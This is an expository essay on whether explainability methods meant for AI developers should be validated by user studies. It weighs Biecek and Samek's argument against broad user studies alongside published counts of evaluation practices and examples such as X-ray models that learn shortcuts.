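# User studies as a validation standard for explainability methods aimed at expert developers

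## What explainability methods are, who uses them, and what it means to validate one

An explainability method is a technique for producing information about how or why an AI model gives its outputs. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units. An automatic training process determines the units' settings, often millions or billions of numbers. People with access to a model can read these numbers but can't tell from them why it called one X-ray normal and the next one diseased. Explainability methods are attempts to narrow that gap. The research field is called "explainable AI", or XAI. "Interpretability" is another name for the same thing, and developers use both terms, according to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018).

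Researchers disagree about how to find out whether an explainability method works. One common way is a user study, an experiment or structured observation in which people use explanations and researchers measure the effect on them. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, argue that reviewers who expect user studies on a wide range of users make it hard to publish tools meant only for the people who build AI models. Others reply that nobody knows whether an explanation explains anything until someone has tested it on people. The debate is hard to follow without some agreement on what counts as a method, who counts as a user and what "validated" means.

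### Kinds of method

Feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a point in a time series, for its contribution to the output. Some methods alter a part and measure how much the output changes. Others use the network's equations to calculate how sensitive the output is to each part. With images, the software usually overlays the scores on the picture as a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

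DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a neural network to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the design of several high-scoring models of the time, and then made heatmaps for it. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, other annotations and the laterality marker, a small letter on the film that records which side of the body is which. This happened because the COVID-19 images came from figures in scientific publications and assorted websites, the negative images came from a single American hospital, and the two sources had different styles of marker. A network can therefore score well on such data by sorting the images by source.

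Concept-based methods describe a model in units larger than pixels, ideally ones people have words for. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes networks that judged from photographs of faces whether a person was smiling, and that consistently classified people in neckties as not smiling. To trace the fault, Stefanowski and his co-workers passed relevance scores backward through the layers, which gave them a heatmap and a list of the neurons (the network's units) most closely tied to the necktie.

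A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts without requiring researchers to name them beforehand. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the internal activity of the network being explained as a combination of entries from a very large dictionary. It is called "sparse" because only a few entries are active at once. A researcher then collects the inputs that activate a given entry and looks for what they share. If nearly all of them contain neckties, the researcher labels the entry "necktie". The label is a guess, and the dictionary depends on settings the researcher must choose. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, complain that nobody has formally tied those settings to what the resulting entries are supposed to explain.

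Mechanistic interpretability is the analysis of a model's internal computations. Its practitioners treat the trained network as a program in an unknown language and try to work out its steps. Suppose a developer examines the X-ray model and finds a unit that is active whenever a bright letter appears in an upper corner. She follows its connections to the COVID-19 score, then sets the unit to zero. If the scores fall for films with that kind of marker and don't change for the others, she has found part of the mechanism. A heatmap would have shown her where the letter is, but she now also knows how it changes the score and where she can intervene.

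The kinds of explanation most common in published research differ from those most used in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, 19% with mechanistic interpretability and 18% with feature attribution, with some overlap between the groups. But when the same team asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 70.6% had used feature attribution. The survey is small, but the difference suggests that the case for or against user studies should consider both feature-attribution heatmaps and other kinds of explanation.

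### Who wants to know what

Consider the X-ray model again, and three people with an interest in it.

A developer here is anyone with technical knowledge who trains, debugs, audits or studies a model. Developers want to know whether a diagnostic model's score follows the disease or some accident of the data, because that determines whether the model will work in another hospital. The COVID-19 model that DeGrave and colleagues tested lost half of its predictive performance on images from elsewhere. Heatmaps suggested that the model might be relying on laterality markers, so they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image. The marker more common in COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Developers can run such tests because they have the model, the data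 and the technical knowledge, and they can tolerate many cluttered heatmaps if one reveals a fault.

A radiologist reading a patient's film has to decide whether to accept or overrule the model's result, but she isn't responsible for retraining the model. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) would call her a domain expert, someone who knows the field of application thoroughly but knows very little about AI. If a heatmap highlights the lower lungs, she looks at them again. She may get more from a contrastive explanation, which gives the features that most influenced the result and the values that would have changed it. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* recommends this form for physicians because it resembles human reasoning that they can agree or disagree with.

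Another user is the patient, who may have to isolate because of the result. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) lists recourse, or grounds to contest the decision, as what people in this position want from an explanation. A heatmap that highlights the letter "R" would not help most patients understand the result. A plain sentence saying that the result may be partly due to a label on the film would give them enough reason to ask for a laboratory test.

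The same fact about the model can therefore give one person something to fix, another a reason to doubt the model, and another grounds for appeal, and a presentation that suits one of these people may be worthless to the others. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds managers, regulators and auditors to these groups, and notes that the formality an auditor needs may clash with the simplicity that end users want. An auditor who probes the model's internals is doing a developer's work, unlike a regulator who reads the auditor's summary.

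### Three levels of evaluation

Most discussions of evaluation start from the scheme in Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), which sorts evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations to do their actual job. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, the experimenter has doctors use it and checks whether they catch more errors, discover new facts or discriminate less. The experts can do a shortened version of the task if time is scarce. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to compare the results with how well explanations written by humans help other humans do the same task, which is a demanding baseline. They call this evaluation difficult and costly, but think it gives strong evidence because it directly tests what the system is for.

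Their leading example is medical, but the scheme doesn't require the experts to be doctors. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the same level with an example in which the experimenter scores a programmer on how well he fixes his code after receiving an explanation. Testing a debugging tool on the real task with real experts therefore means having developers debug with it.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people performing simplified tasks. Lay participants cost less than specialists and are easier to find, and an abstract task lets the experimenter control conditions that would be hard to control in a hospital. In some studies, participants choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output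 and work out what change to the input would produce a different one. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend human-grounded evaluation for general questions about the quality of explanations, such as which kinds people understand best under time pressure.

In functional evaluation, the researcher chooses a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses, and computes it without involving participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once earlier work, such as experiments with people, has validated the type of model or the property. They also allow it when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Outside those exceptions, the value of a functional score in their scheme depends on the strength of the earlier evidence that the property matters to people.

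An expert user study recruits the specialists a tool is for, while a broad user study recruits from the general public or from many kinds of user. A broad study is not necessarily the next best thing to an expert one. Lay people can show whether a colour scale is confusing, but not whether a map of a network's internal connections would help an engineer, because they could not use the map however good it was.

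Most evaluation in practice is functional. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output, and 11% included a user study. Among projects that evaluate explanations, about 20% involve human subjects, according to a figure cited in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022). The two figures come from different collections of papers, and the survey that found 11% excluded human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

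### Four meanings of "validated"

A researcher who reports having validated an explainability method may mean that its explanations are faithful to the model, that they seem plausible to people, that they help people understand the model, or that they improve performance on a task such as finding a fault. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Plausibility and faithfulness diverge most easily, as an invented example shows. A hospital tries out a pneumonia detector whose output depends almost entirely on a tag in the corner of the X-ray, printed by the portable scanner used for the sickest patients. The vendor has tuned its heatmap software to match outlines that radiologists drew, so the heatmap highlights the cloudy patch in the lower lung, and every radiologist who sees it approves. Then an engineer blacks out the cloudy patch, and the pneumonia score moves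 only from 0.91 to 0.90. When she restores the patch and blacks out the tag instead, the score drops to 0.20.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, warn against this kind of tuning. People tend to assume that an explanation truthfully reflects the model's decision process, so a convincing one can lead a doctor to accept a wrong result. Researchers often compute plausibility as the overlap between a heatmap and a region that experts have outlined, which makes it a functional score even though it draws on human judgment.

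A heatmap can be faithful to a model and still not help its developer. In an invented example, a model sorts photographs of moles into benign and malignant and gets 40 out of 200 wrong. Its developer makes a heatmap for each photograph, and all 200 highlight the mole. When she hides the mole, the model does no better than chance, and when she hides the surrounding skin, its output doesn't change. The heatmaps are therefore right about what drives the output. But they highlight the mole in the 40 errors just as they do in the 160 correct answers, and she never doubted that the model depended on the mole. She needed to know which property of the mole misled the model, and a heatmap shows only location. Moshkovitz and colleagues give a similar example from mammography, in which a heatmap correctly marks a lesion that the radiologist had already found but doesn't help with the diagnosis.

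The laterality markers are a real example of a third combination, in which a heatmap is faithful and useful but looks absurd. The heatmap concentrated on a letter in the corner, so it would have failed a test of overlap with the lungs. Swapping the markers confirmed that it was faithful, and it was useful because it looked absurd. It is harder to say whether the heatmaps made the job go better than it would have without them, because DeGrave and colleagues already knew that the model did badly on outside images, and no second team searched for the cause without heatmaps.

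Evidence that an explanation is faithful doesn't show that people understand it, so understanding has to be tested separately. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between faithfulness and understanding with 200 participants, who saw time series with a highlighted stretch and predicted how a simulated AI would classify them. Depending on the group, the highlight overlapped the stretch that determined the classification by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Predictions were worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even at 100%, only some participants predicted well above chance. Across the study, a few participants predicted accurately but described the wrong rule. At least in this task, greater faithfulness did not reliably improve understanding.

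Including people in a study also doesn't settle which of the four claims it supports. Rong and colleagues sorted 97 papers with user studies by what they measured, which included trust, satisfaction, understanding, and joint performance with the AI. Stefanowski reports a user study that measured plausibility, in which 148 people looked at heatmaps of animal photographs and picked the ones they thought best. One method was clearly preferred, and for some animals the choices followed the features that respondents had expected to matter, such as a tiger's stripes.

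### The question in three parts

Asking whether a new explainability method for developers should have to pass a user study raises three questions, which people often answer together.

Whether an explainability method needs to be tested on people depends on the claim made for it. If the claim is only that a heatmap is faithful to the model, an engineer can do much of the checking by blacking out parts of the image and measuring how the model's output changes. But a computed score is at most a proxy for evidence from developers when the claim is that the method helps them understand their models better.

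Whether validation requires human evidence is a separate question from who should provide it. Someone can consider human evidence indispensable and still think two hundred members of the public are the wrong participants for a study of a debugging tool. Even if a broad user study would be useless, a study with expert developers could still be useful.

A reviewer who demands a user study makes it a condition of publication. The first paper could instead present evidence that the method is faithful, claim only that, and leave the study with developers to a later paper, perhaps by another team, though that later paper might never appear.

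Who should take part in a user study and whether the study must come before publication are separate questions, but the answer to the first affects the second. Developers are scarcer and more expensive to recruit than the general public, so requiring them as participants slows the study and strengthens the case for allowing it after publication.

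## The argument against requiring broad user studies

Biecek and Samek object to user-study requirements in a few paragraphs of a position paper they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024. They spend most of the paper arguing that explainability research is progressing slowly because the people in it want incompatible things. They treat the demand for user studies as one symptom of this conflict, so their objection depends on their account of who wants what.

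### Explanations for developers and explanations for everyone else

Biecek and Samek divide the field into two "cultures", RED XAI and BLUE XAI. RED stands for research, explore and debug. A RED explanation is for a developer, who reads it mostly while the model is still in training. It should be faithful to the model and the data and give the developer something to act on. It can be as complicated as the model requires, because they assume a reader with strong analytical skills.

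BLUE is a looser acronym, with letters taken from "responsible", "legal", "trust" and "ethical". A BLUE explanation is for someone like a bank customer or a patient, who encounters the model only once it is making decisions and needs a simple account of where a decision came from. The colours also allude to computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it.

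Biecek and Samek use a hypothetical model to illustrate how different audiences need different things from explanations. The model estimates a person's risk of dying from COVID-19, and health authorities use it to decide who gets a vaccine first. Patients and doctors need the model to be transparent enough to trust. A developer wants to find out where it fails and how to fix it. In the first months of a new disease, she may also want to examine the model for patterns in the disease that doctors don't yet know about.

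Biecek and Samek acknowledge that two categories are too few to cover every use, but they chose two because two are easy to remember. They suggest the name "Purple XAI" for methods that serve both audiences, and they put SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method, in that group. This concession limits their argument, because a method can't be exempted from testing on end users as a developer-only tool if end users see its output too.

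They believe that BLUE gets most of the attention. They go through highly cited review articles from the previous year and find that most discuss trust, fairness and non-technical users, while only a few discuss debugging. They give no counts, so this is closer to an informed impression than a survey. If they are right, it would help explain the behaviour they complain about, because a reviewer who has learned the subject from such articles will think of an explanation as something for an end user and will ask whether any end user has tried it.

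### The argument in steps

Biecek and Samek list five "fallacies" about explainability. One is the belief that a user study is the ultimate validation of a method, and that every paper introducing a new method should therefore include one. Their reasons are spread over two passages, and in order they come to this:

1. Reviewers often ask for a user study when a paper introduces an explainability method, and they often expect a wide range of users.
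2. Some explainability methods are only for developers, and end users never see the output.
3. Testing a method on people it isn't for can give a false picture of its worth.
4. A method is good if it brings its intended users a measurable benefit.
5. So a developer's tool can be good without any support from a broad user study, and a broad user study could make a good tool look bad.
6. So reviewers who insist on broad user studies make it harder to publish useful tools for developers.

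Some explainability tools are used only by developers. Suppose a hospital's engineers use software to sort 50,000 heatmaps into groups of similar ones, and find that one group contains films on which the network used a scanner tag. The engineers remove the tag from the training data and retrain the model. No patient or radiologist sees the groups, so there would be little reason to ask them to evaluate the groups in a user study.

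It is less clear how many tools are only for developers. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 61.8% said the explanations in a recent project were for machine learning researchers and practitioners, 50% said they were for experts in other fields, and 29.4% said they were for non-experts. Some projects had several audiences, so the figures add up to more than 100%. In addition, 44.1% reported difficulty in understanding the results or explaining them to end users, a problem that would rarely arise if only developers ever saw the explanations. An author who asks for an exemption therefore has to show that the tool is for developers alone, and a reviewer can reasonably check this.

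Biecek and Samek write that if a method is meant for expert radiologists who know the technology, testing it on inexperienced medical students may give misleading results. Both groups have medical training. The gap between a member of the public and an engineer who reads network internals is much wider, so the worry applies more strongly to tools for developers.

A broad user study can underrate tools that are useful to engineers and overrate tools that are not. A map of network connections that only an engineer can read would score badly. A tool that puts a red patch over the dog in every photograph of a dog could score well, because the public might find it very clear, but it would be useless to an engineer who already knew that the network was relying on the dog.

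Biecek and Samek's list of fallacies includes a related mistake, which is judging a heatmap by its overlap with an expert's outline. They object that a mismatch may come from the model rather than the explanation, and that a fault in the model is itself an interesting finding. Lay participants who pick the most sensible-looking heatmap would make the same mistake, and would give a lower rating to a heatmap that revealed a fault. Some broad user studies avoid this problem. In forward simulation, for example, participants predict the model's output, so a heatmap that reveals unusual model behavior should help them.

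Even researchers who want far more testing on people share the worry about participants. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, read 128 papers that had tested explanations on people. Many had recruited college students, though earlier research had questioned such experiments when the intended users are pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts. Several had only two or three domain experts, and 13 didn't report how many people took part. Suh and colleagues conclude that general claims are hard to trust when the participants are very few or very unlike the intended users.

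The argument depends most on its standard of measurable benefit, which is also its least precise part. Biecek and Samek call their view utilitarian: "a method is good if it provides a (measurable) benefit". They add that the benefit may be completely different for a lay user, a radiologist and a developer. But they don't say where to look for the developer's benefit, and there are at least two places.

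An explainability tool can improve a model or help a developer work better, and these benefits require different tests. Suppose a tool reveals that a network relies on scanner tags, and the developer corrects the network so that it does better on films without tags. Anyone can measure that improvement without watching a developer at work. The tool might also help a developer find seven faults in an afternoon instead of three. Measuring that benefit requires recruiting developers and giving only some of them the tool.

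When a paper reports that a tool led to a better model, the tool's users were usually its inventors. They know how to read its output better than anyone else, and they may have known what was wrong with the model before they started. Their success shows that the tool can help somebody, but another team's developers, facing an unfamiliar model with an unknown fault, might get nothing from it.

There is also a difference between what makes a method good, which Biecek and Samek state, and what gives other people reason to believe it is good. A reviewer could accept their standard completely and still reply that a paper hasn't shown any benefit to developers.

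### Why the argument doesn't reach studies with developers

Biecek and Samek's reasons against requiring a broad user study don't justify refusing a reviewer who asks for a study with twenty machine learning engineers instead. The engineers see the tool's output and are the people it is for, so the author can't object that they are the wrong participants. If a method is good when it measurably benefits its intended users, then measuring the benefit to engineers is about as direct a test as anyone could design.

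The reasons against the broad study are therefore also reasons for the expert one. Biecek and Samek don't discuss this possibility. They say that a user study "is not always necessary or useful", which leaves open that one is sometimes necessary. But they conclude more generally that user studies are not the ultimate validation and that reviewers shouldn't require them for new methods. Their reasons support this conclusion only for studies of people who will never use the tool.

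The argument against requiring broad user studies would need a further reason to rule out expert studies too. An obvious candidate is that user studies are expensive and slow. Moshkovitz and colleagues remark, anecdotally, that machine learning researchers may avoid them for this reason. But expense and delay are reasons to ask for fewer or later studies, not to think that they would teach us nothing.

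The argument becomes more interesting if it adds that some other kind of evidence can validate these methods as well as user studies do. Biecek and Samek lean towards this view. They think reviewers fall back on user studies because the field has no developed protocols for evaluation, and they call for benchmarks on which researchers could compare debugging tools. Their models include CASP, a long-running contest in predicting protein structures, and the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting how viewers would rate films. Both contests could score entries against correct answers. Their example from explainability is the 2018 FICO challenge, but they concede that its organisers didn't measure explainability in any simple algorithmic way. So in 2024, at least, the substitute for user studies was still mostly undeveloped.

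Biecek and Samek's account of how developers work also makes it harder to justify replacing user studies with tests that involve no developers. They want developers to adopt an "explorer mindset" and look for "unknown unknowns", meaning faults and patterns that nobody thought to look for. They expect that exploring a model will always be creative work that takes knowledge, skill and imagination, however good the tools become. If so, how well a tool works depends partly on the developer using it, and a test without developers will miss that.

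It is difficult to design an experiment around faults that nobody has thought of, because the experimenter needs to know what the fault is to judge whether a participant has succeeded. Someone could therefore defend Biecek and Samek's broader conclusion by arguing that studies with developers measure the wrong part of the job, since they can only include known faults. Biecek and Samek don't make this argument, and it counts equally against benchmarks.

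### What reviewers ask for

Counting could confirm or refute only one part of the argument, the claim about reviewers. Biecek and Samek make this claim twice. In their introduction, they describe a frequent expectation that authors will test new methods on "a wide range of users". Later they say that reviewers often ask for user studies to assess whether explanations are useful, but they don't mention who the participants should be.

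Reviewers may often ask for user studies without often asking for broad ones. A reviewer who writes "please show that this helps practitioners find bugs" is asking for a user study, but not a broad one, and the argument against requiring broad studies gives the author no grounds to refuse. If most requests are like this, the argument applies to only a few of them.

Biecek and Samek draw on their own extensive experience of peer review in this field, but they don't count reviews or quote from any. Such testimony is useful, especially for showing that a practice exists. It is much less reliable about how common the practice is, because authors remember the reviews that annoyed them.

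They do cite two works when they say that the focus on user studies can make it difficult to publish techniques for advanced developers. It isn't clear whether these are examples of papers that reviewers delayed or only examples of such techniques. Samek co-authored both works, so he would presumably know what the reviewers wrote.

The earlier of the two is *Finding and removing Clever Hans* by Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022), which describes tools for finding misleading cues in an image model's training data and making the model ignore them. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the people around him.) The first preprint appeared on 22 December 2019 as "Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis". A version called "XAI for Analyzing and Unlearning Spurious Correlations in ImageNet" followed at an ICML workshop in July 2020, according to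 *Class Artifact Compensation*, a project page of Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where Samek works. The workshop had no official proceedings. The team revised the preprint in December 2020, and it now has the title that Biecek and Samek cite, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. The journal *Information Fusion* published the paper on 3 August 2021, in a volume dated 2022.

The paper therefore took a little over nineteen months to go from first preprint to journal, with a workshop and at least one change of title in between. That is not unusual for a 35-page journal article. The paper had been in print for almost three years when Biecek and Samek cited it as an example.

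The other work fits their complaint better. In February 2022 Frederik Pahde and four co-authors posted a preprint called "PatClArC: Using Pattern Concept Activation Vectors for Noise-Robust Model Debugging". It was still a preprint when Biecek and Samek cited it in 2024. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published the final version, *Navigating Neural Space* by Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, in 2025, about three years after the first preprint. *Navigating Neural Space* proposes a more accurate way to locate a concept, such as a band-aid in a photograph of skin, in a network's internal activity.

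The reviewers may not be to blame for the three-year gap, since the paper changed a great deal in that time. The team grew from five people to eight and dropped the word "debugging" from the title. Correcting faulty models became one of two applications of a more general method. The team may have rewritten the paper to satisfy reviewers who kept asking about users, because other reviewers had found the mathematics unconvincing, or because they had thought of something better. Biecek and Samek don't say, and the dates are consistent with all three explanations.

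Biecek and Samek can't have been referring to the reviews that led to the ICLR publication, because ICLR 2025 took submissions only after their position paper had appeared. The final version also gives little sign that acceptance depended on a user study. The evaluations Pahde and colleagues list in their abstract are computational. They measure how closely the new method matches the true direction of a concept and how much it improves two techniques that depend on that direction.

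The same research group had meanwhile published other tools of this kind. Fraunhofer HHI lists a method for making a network unlearn a bias, presented at the AAAI conference in February 2024, and another for correcting networks selectively, presented at a computer vision workshop that June. The group has placed its debugging tools in a respected journal and at a leading conference, so it isn't shut out of publishing. But the publication list doesn't show how many attempts came before these successes or what reviewers asked for.

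Biecek and Samek mention another reason why academic journals might contain few tools for developers. A tool that leads to better models is a competitive advantage, so a company that builds one may keep it secret. This seems plausible, and it makes the scarcity of published tools weaker evidence about how reviewers behave.

Some researchers call on reviewers to be stricter. Suh and colleagues tell reviewers that they are responsible for pushing back on papers that claim explainability with little or no evidence, and by evidence they mean tests with people. This suggests that they think reviewers don't ask for user studies often enough, whereas Biecek and Samek had complained a year earlier that reviewers ask for them too often.

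The requirement for broad user studies is hard to find even among these stricter researchers, its supposed defenders. Suh and colleagues object to methods that nobody has tested "with the intended end-users". Moshkovitz and colleagues' checklist for evaluating explainability papers includes human testing in the method's intended setting. Neither team asks for a wide range of users. For a debugging tool, the intended users are developers, so both teams are asking for expert user studies, which Biecek and Samek's argument doesn't challenge. Individual reviewers may well be less careful about this distinction than the people who write papers about evaluation.

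### What counts of published papers can and can't settle

Three teams have each found that most published explainability papers contain no user study, which suggests that reviewers don't insist on one.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2023) gives the most relevant count because it covers only papers that introduce an explainability method. It reviews more than 300 of them from seven years of major AI and machine learning conferences. One in five evaluated the method with users, and one in three had only anecdotal evidence, usually a few example explanations that look right. Reviewers therefore accepted about a hundred papers with neither a user study nor a computed score.

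Moshkovitz and colleagues' figure of 11%, from the 617 papers described earlier, is lower still. They describe these as papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024, but their results by conference also include ICLR 2025. The share with a user study varied little, from 8.6% at ICML 2024 to 11.4% at NeurIPS 2023. It was 11% at ICLR 2025, where Pahde and colleagues published. In a smaller check of two more specialised conferences, the share was 19% for computer vision and 20% for language processing.

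This count calls for some caution because a language model did the reading. The team checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The team also drew the 25 at random from answers to twenty different questions, so probably only one or two concerned user studies.

This matters because user studies are rare. If the model had wrongly reported a user study in 12% of the papers that lacked one, its figure would have been close to 11% even if no paper contained one. That is unlikely, because whether a paper reports a study with people is one of the easier questions on the list, certainly easier than whether it is "primarily" about theory. But the true share of papers with user studies could easily be several points higher or lower. The model also recorded only whether a paper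 claimed to include a user study, not who took part or whether the study was any good.

The smallest figure is also the best known, because Suh and colleagues put it in their title. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. They then kept only the 253 whose title or abstract also suggested testing with people. After reading these, they set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method on people. Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%.

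This figure is almost certainly too low. The filter searched only titles and abstracts, so it missed every paper that mentions its user study only in the body. It also required "human", "user" or a close variant just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". The list the team printed doesn't include "study", so an abstract that says "we conducted a user study with 40 engineers" would have failed the filter unless it also contained one of the other phrases.

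The filter was even less suited to finding expert user studies. It didn't match "developer interviews" or "expert evaluation", because neither "developer" nor "expert" is on the list. So the studies that matter most for debugging tools were among those it was most likely to miss. Suh and colleagues didn't read the 18,001 papers that failed the filter, and nobody knows how many of them contain a user study.

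The larger number also has problems, because it includes 4,394 preprints, some of which may never have been reviewed. Apart from review articles, it includes any paper with the right words in its abstract, even one that merely applies an existing method to new data, where nobody would expect a user study.

Suh and colleagues partly anticipate this, pointing out that even if their search was wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people. But Moshkovitz and colleagues' figure is about fifteen times Suh and colleagues' 0.7%, and Nauta and colleagues' is almost thirty times as high. The three teams looked at different sets of papers, so these ratios don't measure the error in the search, but they suggest it could be larger than a factor of ten.

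At least four out of five explainability papers at leading conferences are published without a user study, whether the share that include one is 11% or 20%. The exact figure hardly matters to Biecek and Samek's argument, because these conferences plainly do not require user studies in practice. Computed evidence seems to be much more common, since Moshkovitz and colleagues found that papers claimed to have tested faithfulness about five times as often as they reported user studies.

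However, Biecek and Samek claim only that reviewers often ask for user studies and that this can make publication difficult. Counts of published papers can't refute that, because they exclude rejected papers.

Counting only published papers can hide a strong preference for user studies among reviewers. In a made-up example, one conference receives 1,000 explainability papers, 100 with a user study and 900 without. Its reviewers don't care about user studies and accept a quarter of each group (25 and 225 papers). Another conference receives 1,175 papers, 50 with a user study and 1,125 without. Its reviewers strongly favor user studies, and accept half of the papers that have one (25) and a fifth of the others (225). Both conferences publish 250 papers, 10% of them with a user study, even though at the second conference a paper without a user study is less than half as likely to be accepted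 as a paper with one.

The published papers are ambiguous too. Some may include a user study only because a reviewer asked for one, and others may lack one because their authors talked a reviewer out of requiring it. None of the three headline figures separates tools for developers from explanations for patients, although the argument depends on that difference.

Reviews would be much better evidence than papers, and ICLR posts its reviews online, including those of rejected submissions. A researcher could collect several years of explainability submissions, sort them by intended user, and record whether each reviewer asked for a user study and, if so, with whom. She could then compare how often papers for developers were rejected with and without such a request, among papers that reviewers otherwise rated alike. Biecek and Samek's claim would be much stronger if many of these requests were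 for lay participants to test a debugging tool, and much weaker if nearly all were for practitioners. The comparison would still miss some of the harm they describe, because an author who expects such a request may never submit the paper.

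## The argument for testing explanations with people

Researchers who want explainability methods tested on people give different reasons. Some appeal to the meaning of the word "explanation", some to the purpose of the field, and some to what people do after reading an explanation. These reasons support different tests, and a debugging tool that is exempt from one may still need to pass the others.

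### An explanation has to be understood

Suh and colleagues noticed that papers without human testing almost always report how well the algorithm performs, and sometimes show a few example outputs. They call this circumstantial evidence. They compare an explanation to a signal, which the sender can be sure has worked only after confirming that someone received it and understood it correctly. Until then, in their words, researchers are sending signals "into a void". Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

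1. To explain something is to make someone understand it.
2. The inventors of a method can't tell from its output whether other people will understand it.
3. So nobody knows whether a method explains anything until other people have tried to understand its output.
4. A paper that calls its method explainable claims that the method explains something.
5. So the paper should include evidence from people.

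There is good support for the claim about inventors. Suh and colleagues found papers that treated a method as obviously clear because its explanations were short or in ordinary language, although short texts in a reader's own language often confuse people. They also cite earlier research in which domain experts were vastly overconfident about how well they understood methods they had helped to design. Technical training is no guarantee either. AI experts as well as lay people misread the output of leading methods, according to Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*

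The definition in the first step is easier to dispute. Sokol and Vogt distinguish the act of explaining, which is an exchange between two parties, from what one party gives the other. An unread repair manual still explains a gearbox, in the sense that it correctly describes how the gearbox works. A researcher who has correctly written down how a network computes its output has an explanation in this sense, even if no one else has followed it. But this doesn't help her much, because a manual that no mechanic can follow is a bad manual, and her readers will still want to know whether people can follow her explanation.

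The argument also requires only one person if a signal works as soon as someone has understood it. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers on their X-rays, the predictions changed as their reading of the heatmaps implied. The heatmaps had therefore informed at least one team of developers, and the swap confirmed this better than a questionnaire would have. A paper that reports a case like this meets Suh and colleagues' demand without recruiting participants, though it doesn't show that other developers would read the heatmaps equally well.

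An author of a developer tool can also respond by no longer calling its output an explanation. Suh and colleagues say that algorithmic results are insufficient if a paper's central claim is that the method is "explainable". An author could instead claim only that the software sorts X-ray films into groups on which the network behaves alike, and that this helps locate faults. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly direct their criticism mainly at methods that claim to explain something useful to stakeholders, not at research on model internals whose main aim is scientific understanding.

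Dropping the word "explainability" makes a method harder to justify, because a fault locator has to compete with every other way of locating faults. Suppose an engineer spends an hour tabulating the X-ray model's error rate by hospital, scanner and patient position, and the table identifies the portable scanner as the problem. Software meant to locate faults has to do better than her table. While it was called an explainability method, researchers could limit the comparison to other explainability methods, and reviewers might not have thought of the table.

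The author also gives up the claim that the tool helps anyone understand the model, and developers often need to understand it. Suppose the software shows that the model's errors are concentrated in films with a scanner tag. If the tag is misleading the network, the engineer should remove it and retrain. But these films may simply be harder because the portable scanner is used for the sickest patients, and then there may be nothing to remove. She has to interpret the output to decide between these explanations, and she can get it wrong whatever the paper calls the output.

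So renaming the output fully answers the argument only if nobody has to interpret anything between the output and the repair. If software finds the tag, masks it and retrains the network on its own, it sends no signal to anyone, and a researcher can judge it by testing the retrained network. But many tools for developers need a person to interpret their output. Biecek and Samek's ideal developer explores a model with skill and imagination, which takes a great deal of interpreting.

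### Explainability exists to meet social needs

A year after Biecek and Samek's paper, the same conference published a position paper that comes close to being its opposite. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, argue that user studies are key to understanding the value of explainability methods, because the end goal of explainable AI is to satisfy "societal desiderata". By this they mean what society wants from AI systems, which presumably includes safety, fairness and a chance to contest decisions. The argument needs roughly these steps:

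1. Explainable AI exists to meet social needs.
2. So a method is valuable to the extent that it helps to meet them.
3. Whether it helps depends on what happens when people receive its explanations, and a computed score doesn't measure that.
4. So researchers need user studies to find out how valuable a method is.

Someone who builds debugging tools can accept the first two steps and reject the third. A garage tests brakes on a machine whose readings only a mechanic can use. Passengers benefit from better brakes, but nobody would evaluate the machine by showing them the readings. Similarly, if engineers use a heatmap to stop a diagnostic model from relying on scanner tags, a patient gets a more accurate diagnosis without ever learning that the heatmap exists. The model's accuracy on patients like her is the evidence that the tool has met a social need.

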